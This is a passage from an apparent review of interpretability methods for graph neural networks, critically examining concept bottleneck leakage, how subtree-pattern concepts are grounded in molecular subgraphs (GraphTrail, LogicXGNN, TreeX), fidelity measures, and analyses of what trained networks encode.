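The other explanation is leakage, which occurs when the concept layer passes on information about the class that the concepts themselves do not contain. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model both harder to interpret and harder to correct by editing its concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how extreme it can be. Let $z$ be an image's embedding with $d$ numbers, and let an untrained layer compute $k$ "concepts" $Wz$, where $W$ is a matrix of random numbers.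 If $k\ge d$, a linear classifier on these meaningless concepts can reproduce any linear classifier on $z$ without error. A random $W$ of this size almost certainly has rank $d$, so for every $w$ there is a $\tilde w$ with $W^{\top}\tilde w=w$, and then

$$\tilde w\cdot(Wz)=w\cdot z.$$

With fewer concepts, the bound on the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1-k/d$. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a concept layer has learned the concepts in its labels.

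The theorem does not apply directly to GCBM, whose training pulls the concept layer towards the true scores. But GCBM has 64 concepts per layer and its layers are 64 numbers wide, so the bottleneck is no narrower than the rest of the network. The room left for leakage depends on how closely the predicted scores match the true ones. In their intervention experiments, Niu and colleagues require a cosine similarity of only 0.6, which allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between the predicted and true score vectors.

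One way to test for leakage is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and have the model classify again. If the model relies on the concepts, its accuracy should rise or stay the same. In the image experiments in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose for three models, including one with yes-or-no concepts, but fell sharply for one with continuous concept values. GCBM's scores are also continuous, so the same test would be worthwhile on graphs.

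### Concepts chosen from the data

Niu and colleagues also measured whether GCBM highlights the right parts of molecules. They used two data sets, Solubility and Benzene, in which annotations mark the atoms that are supposed to determine the class. GCBM's AUROC for separating the marked atoms from the rest was 91.2 on Solubility and 83.6 on Benzene, against 80.5 and 75.3 for the best competing method.

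To get these scores, Niu and colleagues took the two patterns with the highest information gain, found every place where they occur, and highlighted the atoms involved. Information gain depends only on the pattern counts and the true classes, not on a trained network, which is why GCBM and GCBM-E have identical scores. An untrained GCBM would have scored the same, and so would one that ignored both patterns. The result shows that simple statistics on subtree patterns can locate relevant structures in these data sets, but it does not show how any network reaches its predictions. Competing methods such as PGExplainer examine a trained network and may do worse because that network relies on something other than the annotated atoms.

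The lead also depends on using two patterns. The score on Solubility falls to 81.2 with five patterns and to 72.8 with ten, the latter below two of the competing methods. On Benzene, the number of patterns makes little difference, and ten do slightly better than two.

### Correcting a model through its concepts

If a model's predictions depend on its concepts, people should be able to correct its errors by editing those concepts. Niu and colleagues tested this on DHFR, a collection of molecules that may inhibit the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase. They edited GCBM's predicted concept scores for misclassified molecules, which corrected 12 of the predictions and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. These figures imply about 750 molecules and 107 errors, so the edits corrected roughly one error in nine. Editing only the misclassified molecules requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

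For GCBM-E, they changed the weights of the final layer instead. They chose two concepts, numbered 20 and 42, which they had matched to two ring systems known from research on the enzyme, purine and pteridine. The changes were meant to help molecules of class 1 that the model had put in class 0. Let $\Delta a$ be the average lead of the wrong class among these molecules and $f$ the average score of the concept. Raising the concept's weight for class 1 by $\Delta w$ and lowering its weight for class 0 by the same amount reduces the lead by $2f\,\Delta w$. Niu and colleagues set

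$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta a+0.2}{2f},$$

so that the correct class leads by 0.2 on average after the change.

| Weights changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 86.1% |
| Concept 20 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 86.8% |
| Concept 42 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 86.5% |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 7 | 87.0% |

The joint change corrects 15 errors, fewer than the 19 that the separate changes correct in total (11 and 8). The net gain is also smaller, at 7 instead of 8. These results contradict Niu and colleagues' description of the joint change as "outperforming the sum of individual interventions on each concept" and their conclusion that the concepts work together. The shortfall would be expected if the two changes correct some of the same molecules. Each change is large enough to reverse the average lead on its own.

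The intervention also changed which class concept 20 favoured. Before it, a high score favoured class 0, with a weight of 0.384 for that class and $-0.011$ for class 1. Afterwards the weights were $-0.037$ and 0.410, which favoured class 1. This reversed the model's explanation of what the ring system means for a molecule, yet accuracy changed by less than one point. Other concepts probably carry much of the same information, in which case the weight of a single concept is a poor guide to its importance.

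### Explaining after training or building the explanation in

The two approaches can produce different errors. GraphTrail leaves the network unchanged, so it can explain networks already in use, but its formula is a separate model that may misrepresent the network. Fidelity measures how often the formula and the network agree. Even perfect fidelity would not show that the network computes its answers the way the formula does, because different calculations can give the same answers on all test graphs.

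Niu and colleagues object to explaining a model after training for this reason. In GCBM, the displayed weights are the ones that produce the prediction, so the last step needs no approximation. The step before it is still uncertain, because an ordinary GIN computes the concept scores, and the labels on those scores are only as accurate as the training made them. Fidelity cannot reveal inaccurate labels, since the explanation and the model always agree. Finding them requires tests for leakage or experiments with random concepts.

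Some newer designs build concepts into earlier steps of the calculation. In the concept graph convolutions of Magister and Liò, each layer describes every vertex by how strongly it belongs to each of several learned concepts. One variant passes only these descriptions between vertices, while another mixes them with ordinary vectors, which can carry information that no concept describes. In *Subgraph Concept Networks*, Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) address the readout, attributing the difficulty of finding concepts in whole-graph embeddings to mean pooling, which dilutes the signal of a few important vertices. Their network therefore sorts vertices into subgraphs and learns concepts for vertices, subgraphs and whole graphs. Unlike subtree patterns, these learned concepts have no fixed definition, so someone has to work out what each one means from examples.

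### Can people read the patterns?

There is little evidence on whether readers understand explanations built from subtree patterns or can use them to predict what the model will do. The "human evaluation" that Niu and colleagues report measures neither, since it consists of a diagram of the model's weights and a comparison of two concepts with the biochemical literature. The user study in *GnnXemplar* (2025) comes closer. It shows participants two explanations of how a network recognises a class of vertices, a picture of a subgraph and a short text, but neither is a subtree pattern.

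Subtree patterns are likely to be difficult to use as explanations because they grow quickly and do not show which nodes are copies of the same vertex. Armgaan and colleagues argue that the trees match the network's calculation but are harder to interpret than subgraphs, which include details the network cannot detect because different subgraphs may produce the same trees. GraphTrail searches for its formula using trees and then replaces each tree with the neighbourhood that most often produces it. The formula's fidelity was measured on the trees, so it may not carry over to the neighbourhoods shown to the user.

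## From a tree pattern back to a subgraph

Chemists describe molecules by their rings and functional groups, which are not easy to recognise in a subtree pattern. A chemist can therefore use an explanation only after each pattern has been matched to part of an actual molecule. This step, called grounding, has no unique result because many subgraphs can produce the same pattern.

### One pattern, nine neighbourhoods

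At height 2, the pattern of vertex 1 in the triangle with a tail is a root with two children, one with two leaves and one with three. In an unlabelled graph, a vertex $x$ has this pattern if it has exactly two neighbours, $y$ with two neighbours and $z$ with three. There are three ways to arrange them:

- If $y$ and $z$ are adjacent, the neighbourhood within two steps of $x$ is the triangle with a tail.
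- If $y$ and $z$ are not adjacent but have a common neighbour besides $x$, then $x$ lies on a ring of four. The two outermost vertices may or may not be adjacent, which gives two neighbourhoods.
- If $y$ and $z$ have only $x$ in common, there are three outermost vertices. The possible edges between them give six neighbourhoods.

Nine different neighbourhoods therefore fit this pattern. One has no ring, and the other eight have rings of various sizes. A two-layer network without degree weights gives $x$ the same embedding in all nine. In real molecules, element labels rule out some of these neighbourhoods, since a carbon leaf and an oxygen leaf cannot be the same atom, but usually more than one remains.

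Armgaan and colleagues point out that any subgraph in a formula can be replaced with another that produces the same patterns, without changing the formula's fidelity. Stating the formula in terms of the patterns avoids this arbitrary choice, they note, but makes the formula harder to read. GraphTrail shows the most common neighbourhood, which is sensible, but the picture then partly describes the data set. If that neighbourhood contains a ring, a chemist may conclude that the network responds to the ring, although the network would give the central atom the same embedding in a neighbourhood with the same pattern but no ring.

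### Where the ring in a "purine ring" comes from

The same problem affects the ring concepts that Niu and colleagues report for their graph concept bottleneck model. On DHFR, the collection of possible enzyme inhibitors, they identify concept 20 as a purine ring, a five-membered ring fused to a six-membered one, and concept 42 as a pteridine ring, two fused six-membered rings. Both concepts are subtree patterns, which contain no rings. To find their chemical meaning, they located the patterns' nodes in the original molecules and extracted the atoms and bonds there, so the bonds that close the rings come from the molecules.

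The patterns alone cannot prove that these rings are present. Joining two copies of a ring system can double a ring's length without changing any atom's pattern, as in the eight-vertex lookalike of the triangle with a tail. Such a molecule may be chemically implausible, and DHFR may contain nothing like it. If so, "purine ring" can be a good label within this data set, provided that the pattern rarely occurs anywhere else.

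One could judge how good the label is by the share of the pattern's occurrences that lie in purine rings and the share of purine rings that contain the pattern. The second share could be low, because a purine with a different side group may have different patterns. Niu and colleagues show sample molecules from both classes but report neither share.

GraphTrail's chemical findings also depend on the drawn subgraphs. Armgaan and colleagues read six of eight known toxicophores (structures associated with toxicity) from its formula for Mutagenicity, although two of the six require extending the structures shown. According to Geng and colleagues, Armgaan's group redrew the published subgraphs by hand because the software sometimes produced impossible ones, such as a ring containing a hydrogen atom.

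### What grounding does to a formula

A formula can lose accuracy when subgraphs replace its concepts. Armgaan and colleagues measured this loss for GLGExplainer, whose concepts are clusters of local explanations. They replaced each cluster with the subgraph nearest its centre and counted the concept as present in any graph that contained that subgraph. Fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.48 to 0 on BAMultiShapes. They attribute the loss to clusters that mix very different structures, so no single member represents the rest. They did not report the same test for GraphTrail.

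Replacing a pattern with a subgraph can change what a formula means, even if the subgraph is drawn correctly. The height-1 pattern $b$ means "exactly two neighbours" and is naturally drawn as a path of three vertices. The three-leaf star contains such paths, but none of its vertices has exactly two neighbours. The star therefore satisfies a formula that requires the path but not one that requires $b$.

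### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

Geng and colleagues designed LogicXGNN to avoid these losses by taking its concepts from neighbourhoods in the training graphs. For each vertex, it first hashes the neighbourhood within $L$ steps, where $L$ is the number of layers. It computes the hash by running 1-WL on the neighbourhood without labels, so the hash describes only the neighbourhood's shape.

Next, LogicXGNN fits a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the network's output from the graph embeddings. The tree uses only a few entries of the embedding and compares each with a threshold. LogicXGNN applies the same thresholds to those entries in every vertex's embedding, which gives each vertex a short string of bits. A predicate is a hash together with a bit string, and it holds for a graph if at least one vertex has both.

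A second decision tree uses the predicates that hold for a graph to predict the class the network assigns it. Each path through this tree joins predicates and negated predicates with "and", and the paths that lead to the same class form that class's rule. The rules never conflict because every graph follows exactly one path.

The last step translates the bits back into labels. Where vertices have the same hash but different bits, a further decision tree learns which labels separate them. It groups vertices that a symmetry of the neighbourhood can exchange, because nothing distinguishes their positions. One of the resulting grounding rules comes from BBBP, a collection of 2,050 molecules classified by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Its predicate holds in either of two cases:

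- A particular position is oxygen, and at least one of four marked bonds joins carbon to oxygen.
- That position is not oxygen, at least two of the marked bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

Users see the rule, the five most common subgraphs for the predicate, and the share of cases in which each subgraph occurs. This is more informative than a single picture because it shows how typical each subgraph is.

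The rules themselves can be less clear. The published depth-3 rules for BBBP use seven predicates, but two have no effect because each leads to the same class whether it is true or false. A reader might assume that all seven matter.

### Data-grounded fidelity

To compare methods by what their users see, Geng and colleagues define data-grounded fidelity. It evaluates each rule on the final subgraphs or grounding rules instead of the abstract concepts. Let $y(G)$ be the network's class for graph $G$, and $r(G)$ the class whose rule holds. If no rule holds, or more than one, the answer counts as wrong. With a weight $w_c$ for each class $c$,

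$$\mathrm{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,[\,r(G)=y(G)\,]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the classes agree and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the test graphs. The weights prevent a large class from dominating the score. If two classes have equal total weight, a rule that gives every graph the same class scores 50%.

The table shows fidelity in per cent, first for the abstract concepts and then for what users see. The models are GCNs, and IMDB is a two-class dataset of actor networks.

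| Data set | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, patterns | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, grounded rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

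LogicXGNN has the highest grounded score on every data set. It was also much faster than GraphTrail, taking about ten minutes on Mutagenicity. It finished on a Reddit collection of 203,088 graphs with a fidelity of 87.4%, but its fidelity on two other large collections was only 59.7% for Twitch users and 65.0% for GitHub users.

Much of GraphTrail's fall from 97.2 to 50.0 on BBBP comes from a bug in its code, which Geng and colleagues identified as the source of the invalid subgraphs. One function matches atoms to positions in the subgraph by their order in two lists, but the orders can differ, and a comment in the code already marks this assumption as incorrect. None of the resulting subgraphs for BBBP occurs in the data, and a formula that gave every molecule the same class would score exactly 50.0. The comparison therefore tests GraphTrail's software more than the idea of grounding each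 pattern in its most common neighbourhood.

The scoring also favours LogicXGNN. A GraphTrail or GLGExplainer concept counts as present only if the graph contains its one subgraph exactly, whereas a LogicXGNN predicate also counts as present if its grounding rule holds, and that rule covers many subgraphs. Allowing GraphTrail several neighbourhoods per pattern would probably raise its score too. GraphTrail's fidelity on patterns, which the bug does not affect, is lower than LogicXGNN's score on Mutagenicity and NCI1 but higher on BAMultiShapes and BBBP. These comparisons are approximate because Armgaan and colleagues define fidelity without class weights.

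### Validity, coverage and stability

Geng and colleagues add three measures of how useful the explanations are, all given as percentages. Validity is the share of subgraphs that occur as fragments of real molecules in the data. Coverage is the share of a class's molecules that the rule still classifies correctly after removing invalid subgraphs. Stability is the number of subgraphs that recur in all three runs, divided by the largest number found in any one run.

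| Measure | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, Mutagenicity | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Validity, BBBP | – | 0 | 100 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity (class 0 / class 1) | 6.1 / 75.0 | 0 / 78.5 | 80.1 / 82.6 |
| Coverage, BBBP (class 0 / class 1) | – | 0 / 0 | 47.9 / 98.2 |
| Stability, Mutagenicity | 40.0 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| Stability, BBBP | – | 20.0 | 60.0 |

The figure of 61.9% contradicts the paper's introduction, where Geng and colleagues write that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity is chemically valid or matches the data. Their results show this for BBBP instead. They may have meant only the short formula pictured in the introduction. They also give 66% as GraphTrail's fidelity on its abstract concepts, but their detailed results list 73.9% for the concepts and 65.9% for the subgraphs.

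LogicXGNN copies its subgraphs from the training data, which guarantees perfect validity, so the coverage figures are more informative. GraphTrail produces a rule for only one class and assigns all other graphs to the other class, so it has no rule for class 0 of Mutagenicity. LogicXGNN has rules for both classes, but its rule for class 0 of BBBP covers fewer than half of the molecules. Stability is harder to interpret because each run also trains a new network. If two networks have learned different things, faithful explanations of them should differ too.

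Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN fully recovers the "exactly two shapes" rule behind the BAMultiShapes labels once the decision tree has ten levels. They present this as a success, but the network's accuracy was only 80.5%, so the true rule would disagree with the network on almost a fifth of the test graphs.

### Structure that the network cannot detect

Geng and colleagues state that hashing neighbourhoods without labels makes their structural patterns as expressive as standard networks. But the hash they define can separate vertices that no message-passing network separates, because it covers the whole subgraph within $L$ steps of a vertex, including edges between the outermost vertices. Information about where such an edge leads takes $L+1$ layers to reach the centre.

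With one layer, for example, the neighbourhood of a vertex in a separate triangle is the whole triangle, while in a ring of six it is a path of three vertices. These neighbourhoods have different hashes, although the two vertices have the same pattern at every height. Hashes can also differ when no edge joins two outermost vertices. Within three steps, the neighbourhood of a vertex in a ring of six is the entire ring, while in a ring of twenty it is a path of seven vertices. The hashes differ because a neighbourhood shows when two walks arrive at the same vertex, which is information missing from the pattern.

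As a result, a LogicXGNN rule may include a closed ring even though the network cannot detect one. Fidelity would not reveal the mistake as long as the ring's presence is correlated with the network's prediction in the data.

The worked example in the paper does not follow this definition. It has a one-layer network and five small graphs, two of which contain a triangle. The vertices of these graphs have six different one-step neighbourhoods, but the example lists only four hashes, one for each vertex degree. Hashing the subtree patterns of height 1 would give this result. If the experiments also hashed patterns, the objection does not apply to them. Otherwise, replacing the neighbourhood hash with the vertex's 1-WL colour after $L$ rounds ($L+1$ for GCN), starting without labels, would fix the problem.

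### TreeX: clusters of similar trees

GraphTrail and LogicXGNN start from exact matches of trees or neighbourhoods. TreeX, introduced in *TREEX* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), instead groups each graph's vertices into a few clusters (three in the experiments) by the distance between their last-layer embeddings. For each cluster, it counts how many of its vertices' trees contain each edge of the graph and keeps the edges with the highest count. These edges form a local concept, with the cluster's average embedding as its vector.

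The one-layer GIN from the first section gives the vertices of the triangle with a tail the values 3, 3, 4 and 2, so the three clusters are {1,2}, {3} and {4}. The tree of vertex 1 contains the edges 12 and 13, and the tree of vertex 2 contains 12 and 23. Only edge 12 occurs in both, so the concept for the cluster {1,2} is a single edge. Keeping only the shared edges removes incidental surroundings, but here it also loses the information that both vertices have two neighbours.

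TreeX then clusters the local concepts of all graphs into 6 to 30 global concepts, depending on the data set, and shows the local concept nearest each cluster's centre. If two global concepts have the same picture, it merges them and averages their vectors. In the example, the concept for vertex 4 is also a single edge. If both became global concepts, TreeX would merge them into one with the value 2.5, although the network distinguishes the vertices they came from.

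A 2026 version of TreeX adds logical rules. Each rule is an "and" of several clauses, and each clause is a concept, a negated concept, or an "or" of two of these. TreeX learns rules for each class and merges them into a shared list of 5 to 20 rules. It combines the concepts' vectors into a vector for each rule, and the weighted rule vectors replace the network's readout. TreeX uses them to reconstruct the network's raw class scores, which the network converts into probabilities. The explanation can therefore reproduce the network's confidence as well as its chosen class.

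### How well TreeX reproduces the network

Lu and colleagues measure the agreement in probabilities as one minus half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the test graphs. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the rules give 0.7 and 0.3, the agreement is 0.8. The table shows this score in per cent for the full method and four reduced versions. BA-2Motifs and BA-Neg are artificial data sets. Two of BA-Neg's four classes are a house without a five-vertex ring and a five-vertex ring without a house.

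| Version | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | BA-Neg | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TreeX | 97.2 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Weighted concepts without rules | 63.5 | 55.6 | 50.9 | 67.8 | 63.8 |
| Shared rules learned directly | 92.3 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 77.4 | 70.2 |
| No negation | 94.8 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 80.2 | 73.0 |
| One concept per clause | 96.9 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 82.1 | 74.1 |

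Leaving out the rules lowers the score by at least 11 points on every dataset. Negation matters most on BA-Neg, as expected for classes that depend on a missing shape. On Mutagenicity, two simpler versions score higher than the full method. The full method can express every rule that has one concept per clause, so its lower score is probably due to the search for rules, though its score also varied by 7.2 points between runs. Lu and colleagues did not test a version without subtrees, arguing that replacing them would produce a different explainer. The experiments therefore do not show whether grouping trees works better than another way of finding concepts.

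They also removed single rules and measured how the class scores changed. Removing the top-ranked rule lowered the score of the predicted class by 1.9 on Mutagenicity and 4.9 on BAMultiShapes. But these scores are TreeX's reconstructions, so the test shows which rules matter to the explanation, not whether the network uses similar rules.

On BAMultiShapes, the rules from Lu and colleagues chose the network's class for 89.0% of the test graphs. One of these rules supports class 1 when a house and a wheel are both present. Lu and colleagues conclude that their rules recover the logic of the labels, but the network classified every test graph correctly, so rules that recovered this logic exactly would have matched the network on all of them.

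Lu and colleagues compare this 89.0% with the 82.7% that Geng and colleagues report for LogicXGNN. On Mutagenicity, the figures are 80.4% for TreeX and 81.4% for LogicXGNN, and on NCI1 they are 74.2% and 73.8%. Lu and colleagues describe the two measures as equivalent, but their measure gives every graph the same weight, whereas data-grounded fidelity weights the classes. The networks also differ, because TreeX explained GINs and these LogicXGNN figures are for GCNs. Geng and colleagues do report LogicXGNN results for GIN, which are 83.0% on BAMultiShapes, 78.0% on Mutagenicity and 74.2% on NCI1, but their GIN was only 80.5% accurate on BAMultiShapes, so even these figures describe a different network. The comparison does not establish which method is more faithful. TreeX's shorter running times are also uncertain evidence that it is faster, because the two groups used different computers.

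### Three ways to ground a concept

GraphTrail, LogicXGNN and TreeX make different compromises between an exact concept and a readable one.

| Method | When a concept is present | What the user sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | a vertex has one exact tree | the tree's most common neighbourhood | the picture adds details that the network cannot detect |
| LogicXGNN | a vertex has a given hash and bit string | several subgraphs and rules about their labels | the hash may itself depend on such details |
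| TreeX | a group of vertices has an embedding near a cluster's centre | the member nearest the centre | different structures share one picture |

GraphTrail has the clearest definition, and it could easily reduce its main weakness by showing several neighbourhoods for each tree, with the share of occurrences each accounts for, as LogicXGNN does for its predicates. A reader who sees that 60% of the occurrences lie on a six-membered ring and 40% on a chain will not mistake the concept for a ring detector. LogicXGNN gives the fullest account of where a concept occurs, but its rules are longer. TreeX can treat near matches as one concept, which is impossible with exact trees, but a reader cannot tell from one picture how varied the cluster is.

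All three also depend on the labels in the data. The public version of NCI1 identifies elements only by number, without a key. Geng and colleagues therefore leave out the rules for NCI1, and Lu and colleagues show fragments of molecules whose elements are unknown. A chemist can learn little from such fragments, even though they can support a high fidelity score.

Geng and colleagues decided against a user study because qualified participants are hard to recruit and lay readers may prefer explanations that are clear but wrong. Validity and coverage avoid these problems, but neither measures whether a chemist understands the explanation.

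## What trained networks keep of the patterns

A network is trained to predict a target, so it may merge patterns with different 1-WL colours if telling them apart does not improve its predictions. It can also give two patterns different embeddings when the difference has little effect on its predictions. Suppose every vertex with pattern $P$ adds 0.500 to a graph's score and every vertex with pattern $Q$ adds 0.501. Replacing $P$ with $Q$ at all 30 atoms of a molecule then changes the score by 0.03, which can change the predicted class only if the score was within 0.03 of the decision boundary. Finding out which distinctions affect a trained network's predictions requires measurements on the network itself.

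### Embedding distances follow the target

Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025), in *WILTing Trees*, compared the distance between two graphs' embeddings, $\lVert h_G-h_H\rVert$, with the distance between their targets. For classification, the target distance is 0 if the graphs have the same class and 1 otherwise. For a numerical target, it is the difference between the two values divided by the full range. For each graph, they calculated the average target distance to its neighbours, the $k$ graphs with the nearest embeddings, and the average target distance to all other graphs. The alignment is the second average minus the first, averaged over the data set. If 80% of a graph's neighbours share its class but only half of the other graphs do, that graph contributes $0.5-0.2=0.3$.

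They trained 48 networks on each data set, varying the layer type (GCN or GIN), depth, width and readout. Training raised the alignment so reliably that the values for trained and untrained networks hardly overlapped, although the training objective did not include alignment. Better-aligned networks also tended to perform better. The table shows the rank correlation between alignment and test performance, which is 1 if the two rankings of the networks are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

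| Data set | Performance measure | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | accuracy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| ENZYMES | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| COLLAB | accuracy | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IMDB-BINARY | accuracy | −0.43 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lipophilicity | error | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.55 |

Lipophilicity is a numerical target (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water), so its negative correlations also mean that better-aligned networks performed better. IMDB-BINARY is the exception, perhaps partly because it contains many duplicate graphs. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023) found in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* that only 421 of the dataset's 1,000 graphs have no identical copy in the collection. A graph's nearest neighbour is therefore often an identical copy, whatever the network has learned.

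The results show that training changes which graphs the network places close together, but not that good alignment causes good performance. Part of the correlation between alignment and performance is almost automatic, because a network can hardly classify well if its embeddings mix the classes.

### A tree with a weight for every colour

To find out which patterns determine these distances, Negishi and colleagues arranged all the colours in a data set as a tree, the Weisfeiler Leman Labeling Tree. Each colour is below the colour its vertices had one round earlier, and the starting colours are below an added root. For the triangle with a tail and the three-leaf star, the colours $b$, $c$ and $d$ are below $a$. In the next round, $e$ is below $b$, $f$ and $s$ are below $c$, and $g$ is below $d$.

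The edge above each colour $c$ has a weight $w_c\ge 0$, and the distance between two vertices is the sum of the weights on the path between their last colours. Vertex 3 and the star's centre have the colours $f$ and $s$, so their distance is $w_f+w_s$. If both weights are zero, the distance is zero and doesn't distinguish these two patterns.

The distance between two graphs is the lowest total cost of moving the vertices of one onto those of the other. Finding the cheapest plan generally takes cubic time, but on a tree it is simple. Three vertices of the star lie below the edge above $d$, against one vertex of the triangle with a tail. Any plan must move at least two vertices across this edge, and the best plan moves exactly two. The same holds for every edge, so

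$$d(G,H)=\sum_c w_c\,\lvert N_c(G)-N_c(H)\rvert,$$

where $N_c(G)$ is the number of vertices of $G$ that have colour $c$ in the round to which $c$ belongs. For the two example graphs, the distance is $2w_b+2w_d+2w_e+w_f+2w_g+w_s$.

The distance needs an adjustment when graphs differ in size. One version divides the counts by the number of vertices, and another adds dummy vertices to the smaller graphs. With all weights equal to $1/6$, the first version gives $5/12$ for the example graphs, the same as the Wasserstein kernel, which it generalises. It suits networks with a mean readout because, like those networks, it gives a distance of 0 between the triangle with a tail and its eight-vertex lookalike. The second version suits networks with a sum readout, because both depend on graph size.

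Negishi and colleagues then fitted the weights to a trained network. They started with every weight at 1 and used gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the tree distance and the embedding distance over pairs of graphs. They reset any negative weight to zero. The table shows the typical error for three-layer networks, as a percentage of the largest distance. The rows for mean readouts use the version that divides by size, and those for sum readouts use dummy vertices.

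| Data set and readout | GCN, equal weights | GCN, fitted | GIN, equal weights | GIN, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, mean | 9.25 | 1.74 | 11.47 | 3.70 |
| Mutagenicity, sum | 5.98 | 0.82 | 13.05 | 3.56 |
| ENZYMES, mean | 12.18 | 2.71 | 11.54 | 5.32 |
| ENZYMES, sum | 6.83 | 1.43 | 9.94 | 3.86 |
| Lipophilicity, mean | 10.92 | 3.11 | 14.12 | 6.31 |
| Lipophilicity, sum | 10.00 | 2.64 | 13.97 | 6.59 |

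Fitting reduces the error by more than half in every row. However, these errors were measured on the same graphs used to fit the weights, and a new graph may contain patterns that are not in the tree.

The tree distance also cannot represent differences that cancel. For example, the one-layer GIN from the first section gives both the triangle with a tail and the ring of four a total of 12, so their embedding distance is 0. Their tree distance after one round is $2w_b+w_c+w_d$, which is 0 only if all three weights are 0. With those weights, the star would also be at distance 0 from the ring, although the star's total is 10. The close fit for GCN suggests that such cancellation has little effect in those networks. Cancellation may explain some of the larger errors for GIN.

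### A small share of the patterns

Most of the fitted weights were close to zero. Negishi and colleagues penalised the total weight for a GCN with a sum readout on Mutagenicity, which made about 95% of the weights exactly zero. The remaining 5% still matched the network's distances much better than equal weights on all colours did. They conclude that the network places graphs according to a small subset of the patterns.

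This fits the earlier finding that GraphTrail's fidelity levelled off at about 50 patterns. Many patterns occur in only a few molecules, so setting their weights to zero hardly affects the fit. The 5% of patterns that remain may be mostly the common ones and cover a large share of all atoms. The selection is also not unique. A colour's count is the sum of the counts of the colours below it, so different sets of weights may fit almost equally well.

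Negishi and colleagues ranked the patterns that occur in at least 1% of the molecules to see which mattered most. With a sum readout, four of the ten patterns with the largest weights matched substructures on a published list of seven associated with mutagenicity, and with a mean readout, three of the ten did. The matches included epoxides (rings of one oxygen and two carbon atoms) and aliphatic halides (a halogen atom on a carbon outside an aromatic ring). The researchers point out that only a tiny fraction of all patterns match the list. A fairer baseline would be the fraction among patterns that meet the 1% threshold, since common substructures are more likely to appear on such a list.

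The name "epoxide", like the "purine ring" of Niu and colleagues, implies a ring that the pattern does not specify. The simplest epoxide, ethylene oxide, has a ring of one oxygen and two carbons. 1,4-Dioxane has a ring of six atoms in which the sequence oxygen, carbon, carbon occurs twice. In both molecules, every oxygen has two carbon neighbours, and every carbon has one oxygen, one carbon and two hydrogen neighbours. Their atoms therefore have the same patterns at every height, and a network with a mean readout must give both molecules the same prediction.

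A large weight means that a pattern moves a graph's embedding a long way. It does not show which class the pattern favours or whether the classifier uses that part of the embedding.

### What single neurons respond to

Distances combine all entries of an embedding. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues studied each entry, or neuron, separately. A neuron has one value at every vertex. They described neurons using simple vertex properties, such as being a carbon atom, being next to an oxygen atom or having more than a certain number of neighbours, and combined these with "and", "or" and "not".

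To score a description, they first apply a threshold to the neuron's values to find the vertices where it is active. They divide the number of vertices that are active and fit the description by the number that are active or fit it. They then multiply this ratio by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on vertices fitting the description. Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 0, 4 and 1 at vertices 1 to 4 of the triangle with a tail. With a threshold of 2, only vertex 3 is active, and only vertex 3 has at least three neighbours. The ratio is therefore 1, and vertex 3 has four fifths of the activation, so "at least three neighbours" scores 0.8. A search extends the best descriptions found so far until they reach a maximum length.

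In three-layer networks, many neurons had simple descriptions. On MUTAG, one responded to nitro groups, another to carbon rings, and a third to atoms, other than fluorine and chlorine, that have exactly one carbon neighbour. Because message passing cannot detect rings in general, the second neuron must respond to patterns that usually occur on carbon rings in this data set.

On IMDB-BINARY, almost all active neurons depended on the number of neighbours, and many descriptions had a perfect score. One neuron responded to vertices with at most seven neighbours and favoured the class "action", while another responded to those with at most five and favoured "romance". A description such as "at most seven neighbours" merges the thousands of patterns in such a collection into two groups. The whole embedding can still keep more distinctions than any one neuron. For example, these two neurons together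 can separate vertices with six or seven neighbours from those with fewer or more.

Xuanyuan and colleagues found that some recognisable neurons contributed little to the prediction, while others favoured both classes or duplicated one another. They also found that longer training made neurons harder to describe, even after performance had stopped improving. A description of a network's neurons may therefore depend on when training stopped. It also depends on which properties the researchers included, because the search can only return combinations of these.

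An embedding may also represent a concept across several entries, so that no single neuron matches it. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) therefore clusters the vertices' whole embeddings and treats each cluster as a concept. A classifier that predicted the target from the clusters alone had an average accuracy of 0.753 over seven data sets, and an accuracy of 1 on the best. A short list of clusters can thus keep much of the information a task requires, but often not all of it.

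### Distances based on structure alone

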